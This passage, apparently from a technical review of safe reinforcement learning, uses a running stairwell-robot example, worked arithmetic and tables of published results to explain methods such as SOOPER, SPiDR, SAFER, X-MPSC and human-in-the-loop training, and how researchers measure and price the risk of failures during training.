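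Suppose the agent draws five models of the stairwell robot, with braking distances of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 metres. If the robot starts braking 1.2 metres from the edge, it stops in time in four of the models and falls in the fifth, so the agent rejects that policy. If the agent instead averaged the five distances, it would get about 1 metre, and the policy would look safe.

A small sample can also miss the danger. If the plausible distances are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.4 metres, a quarter of them are longer than 1.2. The chance that five independent samples all fall below 1.2 metres is about 24 per cent, and with 20 samples it drops to about 0.3 per cent. A safety margin can protect the agent against models close to one of the samples, but not against behaviour that the sampler never produces, such as a skid on a floor that every sampled model treats as dry.

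### Falling back on a safe policy

ActSafe and the sampling method choose a policy predicted to be safe for the whole episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes SOOPER, a method that lets the agent try a policy that is less certain to be safe and switch to a safer one partway through. The safer policy, called a *policy prior*, may come from a simulator or past data. It can be slow and overcautious as long as it stays within the cost budget.

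Before each action, SOOPER calculates

$$\Phi = c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost incurred so far, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes action $a_t$ and then follows the safe policy. The learning policy may act while $\Phi$ is below the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 6. The agent may take an action that would bring $\Phi$ to 9, but the safe policy takes over if the action would bring $\Phi$ to 11.

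The agent trains inside the model, where crashes cause no damage, and learns to outperform the safe policy. A simulated episode ends when the safe policy would have taken over in reality, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. This encourages it to find faster routes that do not trigger a takeover. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it can explore while working on the task rather than in a separate phase beforehand.

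The safety theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. Like ActSafe's, it assumes a bound on the RKHS norm, known limits on how quickly the dynamics and cost can change, and a safe initial policy. The theory treats the cost function as known, but the practical version learns it from data. Wendl and colleagues leave two problems to future work: limits on the probability of reaching particular states, and learning without resets between episodes.

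In simulation, SOOPER started with safe policies trained under altered dynamics and continued learning under the true ones. It stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as every other algorithm that stayed within the limit. Two of the three comparison algorithms had no safety guarantee during learning. The third, SAILR, was a stronger test because it also used a backup policy.

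The most convincing evidence comes from a physical robot, a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, while choosing actions 60 times a second. Delays in its controls and position measurements made the task harder. Across five runs of the experiment, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of a safe policy obtained from a physics simulator and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout training.

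This shows that an agent can improve on real hardware while respecting a cost budget, but not that the car could have learned safely without the earlier policy. The budget limits only the average cost, so the car may still occasionally hit a tyre.

### From Gaussian processes to neural networks and images

Gaussian processes become impractical with large amounts of data or many inputs, so the larger versions of ActSafe and SOOPER use ensembles of neural networks. Each network learns to predict the next state, and the agent uses the differences between their predictions to estimate uncertainty. This works well in many experiments, but the safety proofs require the true dynamics to lie within the estimated range, and an ensemble does not guarantee that.

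An ensemble of five networks trained on the same dry-floor data might all predict that the robot will stop within a metre, even on a wet floor where it needs 2 metres. Their agreement would make the wrong prediction look reliable. A Gaussian process could make the same mistake if the robot had no sensor for wetness, because wet and dry states would look identical. If the state did include wetness, the Gaussian process's uncertainty would normally increase far from its data, whereas an ensemble's might not.

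The practical version of ActSafe also replaces the search for the worst model with a penalty. It adds $\lambda\lVert\sigma_n(s,a)\rVert$ to the cost of each step, where $\lambda$ controls how pessimistic the agent is. As and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune. The agent may underestimate the danger if $\lambda$ is too small, and a large $\lambda$ can make every new action look too dangerous to try.

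SOOPER's theorem gives a value for this penalty that is large enough to guarantee safety:

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

The constant $\bar{C}$ depends on the largest possible cost and on the kernel, $d_S$ is the number of state variables, and $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise. With $\bar{C} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $d_S = 4$, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the penalty is 5,940. A model uncertainty of 0.001 would add about 6 to the cost of every step, or nearly 600 over a long episode after discounting. With a budget of 25, the safe policy would take over immediately and stay in control until the model became much more accurate. The theorem would still hold, but the agent could learn only from the safe policy's behaviour.

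Image inputs add another source of error, because the agent has to infer the current state from pixels before it can predict the next one. As and colleagues tested agents with image inputs in Safety Gym. They let each algorithm collect data for 200,000 steps (200 episodes of 1,000 steps) without an enforced cost limit before they began to judge safety. Afterwards, ActSafe violated the limit much less than the comparison methods did, although it earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method. On harder versions of the tasks, where the agent received little reward until it reached its goal, ActSafe exceeded the limit once.

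The 200 warm-up episodes made up less than 5 per cent of the training data, but a physical robot would have needed supervision or another form of protection during them. After the warm-up, ActSafe updated its policy with LB-SGD, the log-barrier method. When As and colleagues replaced LB-SGD with a Lagrangian method, the agent no longer stayed within the limit, even though it had the same initial data.

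In their image experiment, Wendl and colleagues gave SOOPER a policy already trained under different dynamics, so the agent was protected from the start. The agent controlled a cart and pole using three small greyscale images at a time. It stayed within the cost limit and achieved nearly the best possible reward. Its image encoder, the network that turns pixels into a shorter list of numbers, also came from the earlier training. The test shows that SOOPER can safely adapt an existing vision system, but it does not show that SOOPER can safely learn both vision and control from scratch.

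### How accurate the model has to be

A model can prevent most failures and still be too inaccurate for a rare catastrophe. Wang and Zhu give a bound that shows how small the error must be. If the true next state falls outside the predicted range with probability at most $\delta_M$ per step, the probability that the agent is safe at step $t$ is at least

$$(1-\delta_M)^t$$

If the error probability is one in 1,000 per step, the theorem guarantees only an 82 per cent chance of completing a 200-step crossing without a fall. The real chance could be much higher, because most prediction errors would not cause a fall. Guaranteeing fewer than one fall in 100,000 crossings this way requires an error probability below about one in 20 million per step.

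Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the model is that accurate would take about 60 million steps with no prediction outside the range. This is the same amount of driving as the 300,000 crossings without a fall needed to test the fall rate directly. The model's advantage is that the robot can detect an error without falling. For example, stopping 10 centimetres later than predicted in the middle of an empty room shows that the model is wrong without causing any damage.

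VELM responds to such errors by widening its range or finding a new formula, but it can correct only the errors it has encountered. Suppose its data contains 10,000 steps, and the next 200 come from the same conditions. Even if the formula was fixed beforehand, there is about a 2 per cent chance that at least one of the new steps will have a larger error than any in the data. If the robot moves to a wet floor, the chance could be far higher, because the new steps no longer resemble the old ones. The first sign of the problem may be a longer skid, either in the open or beside the stairs, where the robot could fall.

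## Can the failures be moved to simulators, past data or human supervisors?

Developers can move many failures out of unsupervised training, but each method has a drawback. A robot can fall in a simulator without damage, though the simulated stairwell may differ from the real one. Records of past accidents can help the next robot avoid repeating them, but those accidents have already happened to another robot. A person at the controls can prevent a fall only by watching closely and reacting in time.

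### Training in many simulators at once

No simulator matches the real world exactly, and roboticists call the difference the *sim-to-real gap*. The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which engineers train one policy to work across many versions of the simulator, with different friction, masses or motor strengths. The policy normally has to meet its safety limit only on average across these versions, so it can still be unsafe in some of them. Suppose the stairwell robot trains on a thousand simulated floors and falls every time on the slipperiest one but never on the others. Its average fall rate is 0.001, which just meets the budget, but if the real floor is that slippery, the robot will fall on every crossing.

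As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, give a bound on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated average:

$$J_c(\pi, p^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[J_c(\pi, \hat{p}_\xi)\bigr] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(\hat{p}_\xi, p^*)\bigr]$$

Here $p^*$ is the real dynamics and $\hat{p}_\xi$ is a simulator with physical settings $\xi$. $D$ measures how far apart their next-state predictions are, and $L_C$ limits how quickly the expected future cost can change between nearby states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so even a small error matters if it recurs at every step.

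Calculating $D$ requires data from the real robot, so SPiDR estimates the risk from disagreement between simulators. At each step, several versions of the simulator predict the next state from the same state and action. The algorithm adds $\lambda v(s,a)$ to the cost, where $v$ is the variance of the predictions, summed over the state variables. Suppose three simulators agree that the robot will slow to 1 m/s after braking on carpet, but predict 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 m/s on tiles. Counting only speed, the variance is zero on carpet and 0.04 on tiles. With $\lambda = 0.01$, each braking step on tiles adds 0.0004 to the cost, so three of them would exceed the budget of 0.001. The robot therefore learns to slow down before it reaches the tiles.

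As and colleagues report that policies trained this way met their cost limits on two physical robots without practice on the hardware. The policies earned at least as much reward as those trained with ordinary domain randomisation, a method that could understate the real costs. Disagreement between the simulators rose sharply when a four-legged robot stumbled or flipped, which supports using disagreement as a warning.

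However, the safety theorem assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulators' true error. Like the neural-network ensembles described earlier, the simulators can all make the same wrong prediction. If every version leaves out water on the tiles, for instance, their predictions can match and the penalty is then close to zero.

Developers also still have to test the result in the real room. By the earlier $3/p$ calculation, confirming a fall rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 crossings without a fall. If the simulators have missed something important, the robot may fall on the first crossing.

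### Rehearsing failures that have already happened

An agent without a simulator can build small ones from its own mistakes. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, alternate between exploring the real environment and practising offline:

1. The agent explores, and the algorithm divides the states it has visited into boxes. Every state where harm occurred must lie in a box marked unsafe.
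2. The algorithm uses the log to estimate how often each action leads from one box to another.
3. If failures are too frequent, a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe box, looks for a *counterexample*. This is a minimal part of the model that is enough to break the safety requirement.
4. The agent practises inside the counterexample by replaying recorded moves, with a penalty for reaching an unsafe state. It then returns to the real environment.

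After a few falls, the stairwell robot's counterexample might contain only the strip of floor in front of the stairs and the action of driving forward. The robot could then rehearse approaching the stairs hundreds of times without another real fall.

In preliminary tests on four small navigation tasks, the paper reports an average 40.3 per cent reduction in safety violations compared with standard Q-learning and DQN. But that figure is actually the average relative increase in the *safety rate*, the share of episodes without a violation. The detailed results imply that violations fell by about 29 per cent on average:

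| Task | Safety rate, standard algorithm | Safety rate, with counterexamples | Reduction in violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete grid | 29.9% | 57.2% | 39% |
| Frozen lake | 33.9% | 44.3% | 16% |
| Hybrid grid | 54.8% | 68.7% | 31% |
| Mars rover | 68.1% | 77.5% | 29% |

This is a useful improvement for an agent that starts with no knowledge of the danger. But the agent can rehearse a failure only after it has happened, so the method mainly prevents repeats. Even on the safest task, more than one episode in five ended in a violation. That rate might be acceptable for a robot that bumps into furniture, but not for one that could fall down stairs.

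### Past data that includes failures

Past data can also prevent a robot's first failures if another robot has already had similar ones. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) uses such data to learn *skills*, which turn a simple command into a suitable movement. A robot with a new task then learns which commands to give instead of learning every movement from scratch.

They tested this on simulated grasping tasks based on the board game Operation, in which a robot arm has to lift an object out of a container without touching the sides. A scripted controller with random noise added to its movements produced at least a million steps of training data. Each step had a label for whether the arm touched the container and whether the attempt succeeded. The main part of the training objective is

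$$\log p(a_{safe}\mid s,k) - \lambda \log p(a_{unsafe}\mid s,k)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the skill model gives to an action in state $s$. Training raises this probability for safe actions and lowers it for unsafe ones. The variable $k$ summarises recent camera images, so it can include an obstacle that is no longer in view. Without $k$, the success rate stayed below about 10 per cent on the two tasks that Slack and colleagues checked. With it, the rates were 87 and 54 per cent.

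The table compares SAFER with PARROT, which learns skills only from good examples, and with an algorithm that learns from scratch. Each trained for 50,000 steps on six new tasks:

| Task | Violations, from scratch | Violations, PARROT | Violations, SAFER | Success, PARROT | Success, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045 | 6,332 | 610 | 0% | 21% |
| 2 | 876 | 307 | 51 | 13% | 87% |
| 3 | 1,055 | 13 | 10 | 26% | 89% |
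| 4 | 2,736 | 541 | 455 | 16% | 28% |
| 5 | 2,188 | 2,414 | 1,707 | 34% | 54% |
| 6 | 756 | 932 | 7 | 6% | 83% |

Across the six tasks, SAFER had 2,840 violations and PARROT had 10,539, slightly more than learning from scratch. Much of PARROT's total came from the first task, but it also did worse than learning from scratch on two others. Slack and colleagues explain that a model trained only on safe actions isn't trained to give unsafe ones a low probability. Such models can even give unfamiliar actions a higher probability than familiar ones.

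SAFER therefore reduces violations on each new task, but its training data must include earlier violations, which the comparison excludes. This is worthwhile if the earlier failures happened in simulation or a company already has records of them. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not generalise well if no such records exist and nobody can simulate the failures.

### When the data is too small or too narrow

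Even data that includes failures can leave an agent unable to explore. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) varied the amount of initial data in three simulated navigation tasks. Their algorithm used demonstrations of reaching the goal and of breaking the safety limit. From these, it learned a *safe set*, the states from which it predicted the agent could continue safely to the goal.

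With fewer than 125 demonstrations, the agent earned no reward on the simplest task. In a task with a narrow passage, it needed at least 50. The early policy often failed to reach the goal, so the algorithm removed more and more states from the safe set. Eventually the algorithm classified every move as unsafe, and the agent stayed at the start. Such an agent causes no harm, but it collects no data that could correct the mistake.

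Quessy and colleagues prevented this by discarding recent episodes if their reward was too low, a technique they call *optimistic forgetting*. The simplest task then needed only 25 demonstrations, and the agent learned a third task that it had previously failed to learn with any amount of data. But the gains they report are in reward, and the agent may have hit something in a low-reward episode. Discarding that episode could remove evidence that a safety predictor needs.

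They also compared sources of data, using 200 demonstrations each time, half of which broke the limit. With data from a hand-designed controller, the agent learned a basic route quickly but struggled to explore safely beyond it. With more varied data from an agent that had explored, learning was slower at first, but the safe set was larger after 50 further episodes. The exploring agent had trained for 4 million steps to produce this variety, and its designers selected runs in which it hit the obstacle. These collisions are harmless in a simulator, but collecting the same data on a real robot would cause the failures that safe exploration is meant to prevent.

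A careful controller leaves an even larger gap in the data, because it never crosses the safety boundary. If it always stops the stairwell robot two metres from the edge, a safety predictor that marks everything closer as dangerous fits the log as well as one that marks nothing as dangerous. More data of the same kind could not show which predictor was right, as with the untested grate over the stairwell.

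### What a careful controller can teach

Data from a careful controller shows how the robot moves, even if the data includes no failures. An agent can use this data if the designers specify the safety limits separately. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with a method called X-MPSC. The method starts with 8,000 samples from a safe but inefficient controller, which a robot recording 50 samples per second could collect in under three minutes.

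X-MPSC trains five neural networks to predict the next state. When the policy proposes an action $u$, the algorithm looks for a plan of $N$ actions, $v_0$ to $v_{N-1}$, whose first action is as close to $u$ as possible:

$$\min_{v_0,\ldots,v_{N-1}} \lVert u - v_0\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_k^{(i)} \subseteq X, \quad E_N^{(i)} \subseteq X_{term}$$

$E_k^{(i)}$ is the range of states that network $i$ predicts after $k$ steps, and $X$ is the set of permitted states. The plan must keep the predicted range inside $X$ at every step for all five networks, much as Vignola and colleagues required a policy to be safe in every sampled model. It must also end in $X_{term}$, a region where a backup controller is expected to keep the robot safe indefinitely.

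The robot takes the first action and plans again. If it cannot find a new plan, it follows the rest of the previous one, which should still lead to the safe region. This region starts small and grows as the robot collects more data, but the algorithm delays each expansion so that the robot doesn't explore faster than its model can learn.

In four simulated tasks, X-MPSC generally had far fewer violations than existing methods. Two of those methods had learned from data that deliberately included violations, so this is strong evidence that knowing how a system moves can partly replace examples of failure. X-MPSC still had violations, but adding a rough physics model, with parameters wrong by 20 per cent, reduced them by about a factor of ten. The agent then had none on the pendulum and almost none with a drone. Balancing a pole on a cart remained difficult because the system is unstable from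 the start and small movements soon take it beyond the initial data.

The guarantee assumes that the networks' predictions cover the real motion, but Gronauer and colleagues acknowledge that a model is reliable only where it has data. The planner can also fail to find a valid plan. This usually happened on at most 2 per cent of steps, but on a two-jointed arm it reached 39 per cent in the worst case. X-MPSC must also describe the permitted region with linear inequalities that all hold at once. That works for a speed limit or a straight wall, but not for a stairwell in the middle of a floor, because a region described this way can't have a hole in it.

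Someone also has to provide the safe controller. Gronauer and colleagues say a simple one may take only a few attempts by trial and error. Those attempts do little harm in a simulator, but on a physical robot they carry some of the risk the method is meant to remove.

### Human corrections that teach

In the Atari study, a person blocked catastrophic actions. On physical robots, people often intervene because the robot is stuck or doing the task badly, even when there is no danger. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that uses such corrections. Its robot arms learned to assemble parts of a computer and a car dashboard, and to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip.

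Training begins with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. The robot then practises using camera images, while an operator watches and can take control with a hand-held device. Half of each training batch comes from a store that initially holds the demonstrations, and half comes from the robot's own practice. A network trained in advance classifies each attempt as a success or failure.

Luo and colleagues report near-perfect success on almost all tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the real robots. On average, these robots succeeded about twice as often as robots that only imitated the same amount of human data, and they finished 1.8 times faster. The operator's corrections mainly taught the robot how to recover from mistakes and were not the main protection against damage. For tasks involving contact, a separate low-level controller limited how far each command could move the arm's target.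 Luo and colleagues say that this controller must be safe enough for the robot to explore with random actions.

When a human supervisor corrects a mobile robot, the correction can both prevent a failure and serve as training data. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a wheeled delivery robot to move along a corridor where people sometimes stepped into its path. They also trained it and a four-legged robot to follow a person. A supervisor could take over with a joystick at any time. The algorithm then learned a value of 1 for the supervisor's action and −1 for the robot's overruled action, and it needed no other reward.

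Each robot trained for 2,000 steps, with about 7 minutes of human supervision, and finished within 15 minutes. In later tests the robots succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the sub-task. The delivery robot made all 20 of its emergency stops correctly, which is an excellent result for such short training, but 20 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. Peng and colleagues do not report how many collisions occurred during training, so the results are better evidence that the robots learned quickly than that the method prevented harm.

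### Handing corrections to a learned agent

Constant supervision takes a lot of human time, so researchers have begun to automate it. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) builds on HIL-SERL with an agent that decides when and how to help the robot. The agent can leave the learning policy in control, steer the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or run a task program that combines movements and gripper actions. A person can still override all three in an emergency.

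The intervention agent learns which option leads to success, with a small penalty each time it uses help. At regular intervals it must also leave the policy unassisted for a while to measure how well the policy performs alone. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent as its success rate rose from zero to 88 per cent.

Lin and colleagues compared four systems on five tasks with a physical arm. The table gives average success after training, and the share of training steps under human control:

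| System | Success | Human-controlled steps |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

UniIntervene++ trained for 29 to 131 minutes, depending on the task. Inserting a USB plug took 29 minutes, with a person in control for 0.96 per cent of the steps, or about 17 seconds. The percentage measures how long the person was in control, not how many times they took over.

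Total assistance remained high, at 56 per cent of steps, but almost all of it came from automated helpers that engineers had to provide in advance. In tests on two tasks, the robot never succeeded without the task program and succeeded about half the time without the steering. The system therefore saves an operator's time partly by requiring more engineering work beforehand.

Most of the human intervention steps that UniIntervene++ saved were probably for teaching the robot. In one example, the gripper closed without picking up the ring. AutoSERL, an earlier system, returned the arm to the planned path and continued without the ring, so a person would have had to step in. UniIntervene++ reopened the gripper and tried again. This helped the robot learn, but the empty gripper did not endanger anyone.

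The remaining human takeovers were for safety rather than routine teaching. Lin and colleagues say they happened mainly early in training, when the inexperienced policy could enter unsafe states. The intervention agent's reward depends on task success and how much help is used, and includes no penalty for harm. An emergency takeover can shorten the time the policy runs alone, but it does not directly teach the agent to predict danger. The drop from 54 to 0.77 per cent is therefore strong evidence that software can take over routine teaching, but it doesn't measure how much harm the software prevented.

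A supervisor who takes control for only 17 seconds in half an hour still has to watch for emergencies for the whole half hour. On a slow robot arm with limited force, a late reaction may do little damage. A stairwell robot travelling at 2 m/s needs 2 metres to stop, and it covers another 2 metres if its supervisor takes a second to react. The supervisor would therefore have to recognise the danger when the robot was at least 4 metres from the edge and still appeared to be driving normally.

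## How do researchers decide how much risk to accept during training?

Researchers usually choose a safety standard before training starts: a limit on average cost, a limit on the chance of failure in each episode, or no failures at all. A supervisor, a simulator or a learned model can lower the risk, but researchers still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The same policy can meet one of these standards and fail another.

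### One robot and three standards

Suppose the stairwell robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends within half a metre of the edge, and 100 for a fall. Its designers are considering three standards for a training run of 10,000 episodes:

- an average cost of at most 2 per episode
- a chance of a fall of at most one in 1,000 per episode
- no falls in the whole run

The table compares three policies, each held fixed for the whole run to keep the arithmetic simple.

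| Policy | Steps near the edge per episode | Chance of a fall per episode | Average cost | Average falls in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 1.2 | 100 |
| Slow | 1.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.55 | 5 |
| Creeping | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The fast policy has the lowest average cost because it moves past the edge quickly, yet it falls about 100 times. It meets the limit on average cost but fails the other two standards. The slow policy meets the limits on both average cost and falls per episode, but its chance of finishing the run without a fall is below 1 per cent. The creeping policy never falls, but it exceeds the limit on average cost.

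The designers could set the cost of a fall at 1,000 instead of 100. The fast policy would then exceed the cost limit, while the slow one would still just meet it. But the designers would again be guessing a penalty, which the cost budget was meant to make unnecessary.

A ban on falls is also hard to check. To have a 95 per cent chance of completing 10,000 episodes without a fall, the robot needs a fall rate of about one in 195,000. By the earlier $3/p$ calculation, confirming that rate would take about 584,000 episodes without a fall, 58 times as many as the training run. Researchers who promise no failures therefore have to rely on the assumptions behind a proof, or on a barrier that the robot cannot cross, rather than on counting episodes.

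### Measuring harm during training

Most benchmarks report the *final cost*, the average cost per episode of the finished policy, which leaves out any harm done during training.

The cost rate covers training, but it divides the total cost by the number of steps, which makes slow learners look safer. Suppose two robots each fall 50 times, one in 1,000 episodes and the other in 100,000 episodes of the same length. They have done the same damage, but the slower learner's cost rate is a hundred times lower. A plot of reward against total violations avoids this problem because it shows how many times a robot fell before reaching a given level of skill, though it leaves out how long the robot took.

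None of these measures shows whether the harm came in short or long stretches. One robot might cross a limit ten times for a single step, while another crosses it once and stays there for ten steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that the long stay is usually more harmful. They also consider it less informative, because brief crossings give the agent more data about where the safety boundary lies. Their measure, *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), starts from a batch of episodes $D$:

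$$MCC(D) = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau}{l_\tau}, \qquad EMCC = \mathbb{E}\bigl[MCC(D)\bigr]$$

Here $d_\tau$ is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in episode $\tau$, and $l_\tau$ is the episode's length. If $MCC(D)$ is 0.3, the robot stayed unsafe without a break for 30 per cent of the worst episode in the batch. Eckel and colleagues calculate it separately for each third of training and average only the worst 10 per cent of batches.

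Researchers trained five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks for 10 million steps each, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The table shows three of the algorithms. SAC-Lagrangian adds a Lagrangian multiplier to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also learns from old data.

| Task | Algorithm | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Cost rate | Final cost | Reward |
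|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 75 | 20 |
| Circle | CPO | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 13 | 36 |
| Circle | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 182 | 58 |
| Goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 27 | −1.6 |
| Goal | CPO | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 43 | −0.4 |
| Goal | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 57 | 26 |
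| Hopper speed limit | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 15 | 868 |
| Hopper speed limit | CPO | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 19 | 531 |
| Hopper speed limit | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 265 | 1,217 |

The final costs come from three random seeds with ten test episodes each, so small differences mean little. For example, TRPO-Lagrangian's final cost of 27 on the Goal task is too close to the limit of 25 to count as a clear failure.

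On the same task, CPO's final cost averaged 43 across all episodes, but Eckel and colleagues also report an average of 85 over the worst half. The other half must therefore have had little or no cost. A robot that is safe in half its episodes and spends about 85 steps in danger in the rest needs different repairs from one that spends 43 steps in danger every time.

On the Circle task, SAC-Lagrangian had about twice TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rate, but its EMCC in the middle of training was only a third as high. Eckel and colleagues conclude that TRPO-Lagrangian explored more dangerously. The comparison is weak evidence about which algorithm was safer, because EMCC counts only the worst episode in each batch, and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch while SAC-Lagrangian collected one. If 1 per cent of episodes scored 0.8 and the rest scored 0.1, the average over the worst tenth of batches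 would be 0.17 with one episode per batch and 0.80 with twenty, even though the robot behaved identically.

Circle2D, a small test world they designed, gives better support for the measure. On its hardest level, CPO and an algorithm called WCSAC had the same cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, even though CPO used larger batches, which would tend to raise its EMCC.

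A low EMCC can also be misleading. On three of the four Circle2D levels, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden region. It took the shortest path, so its unsafe runs were short, but its final cost was about 9, above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. EMCC suits harm that builds up over time, such as overheating, but not catastrophes. If the stairwell robot falls at the last time step of a 200-step episode, its longest unsafe run is one step and the episode scores 0.005.

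### How a larger penalty slows learning

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) measured how much caution slows learning. Their algorithm, SMBPO, learns a model of how the robot moves and practises inside it, looking ten steps ahead. An engineer specifies the unsafe states in advance. The algorithm treats each one as a state the agent cannot leave, with a reward of $-C$ at every step from then on.

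They also derive how large $C$ must be. Some states are not yet unsafe but make harm inevitable, such as driving at 2 m/s a metre from the stairs. If harm always follows within $H$ steps of entering such a state, and ordinary rewards lie between $r_{min}$ and $r_{max}$, the best policy never takes an unsafe action as long as

$$C > \frac{r_{max} - r_{min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the per-step penalty $C$ must exceed 0.22 for a robot that falls within 20 steps, for a total discounted penalty of about 22. If harm can take 200 steps to appear, $C$ must exceed 6.5, and the total is about 650. This partly answers the objection that nobody can know in advance how large the penalty must be, but only if the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agent also needs an accurate model to find the best policy under that penalty.

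Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to environments where outcomes depend on chance. They call an action *p-safe* if the best possible behaviour afterwards keeps the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state below $p$. But their formula for the penalty works only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$, where $q$ is the smallest chance of harm within $H$ steps after an action that is not p-safe. They note that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, so no penalty satisfies the formula. This is a difficulty with penalties in general, because two actions can have risks just above and just below the limit, and however large the penalty, some pairs will be so close that a little extra reward outweighs the difference in risk.

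The experiments used four simulated robots. Three had to run without falling over, and the fourth had to run without touching the ground with its head. Thomas and colleagues plotted reward against total violations, averaged over five runs. SMBPO earned rewards similar to or better than those of four model-free safety methods, with a fraction of their violations. When the researchers set $C$ by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but the agent took longer to earn high rewards.

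They also tested the algorithm that SMBPO extends, which corresponds to $C = 0$. It was about as sample-efficient as SMBPO but had more violations. SMBPO's safety proof assumes the worst of several plausible predictions. The practical algorithm uses their average, which is less cautious, because the worst case seemed to discourage exploration too much.

### Putting a price on failures

If every failure can be repaired, a company can choose between fast and careful learning by adding up the bills. Suppose a bold method takes 10,000 trials and causes 40 falls, while a cautious one takes 60,000 trials and causes 2. A trial costs $1 and a fall costs $F$. The two methods cost the same when

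$$10{,}000 + 40F = 60{,}000 + 2F \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F \approx 1{,}316$$

If each fall only dents the bumper and costs $200 to repair, the bold method costs $18,000 in total and the cautious one $60,400. If each fall wrecks a $20,000 robot, the bold method costs $810,000 and the cautious one $100,000.

This calculation assumes that training can continue after a fall. If the company has only one robot and can't replace it, the bold method will wreck it after 250 trials on average, and even the cautious method has only a 14 per cent chance of finishing training.

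The sum is even less help when a fall could kill someone at the bottom of the stairs. Suppose falls usually cost $200, but the bold method also has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing someone during training, while the cautious method has none. If the company prices a death at $10 million, the bold method's expected bill rises by $10,000 but is still the lower of the two. At $100 million, it rises by $100,000 and the cautious method becomes cheaper. The choice therefore depends on the price put on a death, which no experiment can determine, and the person at risk may have had no say in it. An infinite price doesn't help either, because it would make a one-in-ten chance of a death no worse than a one-in-a-billion chance.

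When harm is irreversible, it is more sensible to limit its probability first and then compare prices only among the methods that meet the limit. If the limit is one in 1,000 for the whole of training, the risk per trial can be at most about one in 60 million for a method that needs 60,000 trials, and one in 10 million for a method that needs 10,000. Sample efficiency improves safety here because a shorter run gives the robot fewer chances to fail.

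Researchers can also set a probability limit for deploying a trained policy. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which concerns industrial processes, proposes deploying a policy only when the chance of wrongly approving an unsafe one is below a set limit, with a conventional controller as the fallback.

Outcomes can be hard to price even when nobody is in danger. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) analyse a factory heating network where the agent had to balance fuel costs against reliable heat and wear on the equipment. They say that reliability and wear cannot be converted directly into money. The engineers instead gave them relative weights, using the existing rule-based controller as a reference for what was reasonable.

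### Who set the limits in real plants

Cooling and heating systems are among the best places to study these decisions in practice, because a mistake can damage equipment but the temperature usually changes slowly enough to measure. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) let an agent explore on a working server floor at a large data centre. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead trained an agent on old records before giving it control of cooling units in a commercial data centre in China. The table compares both studies with the heating network.

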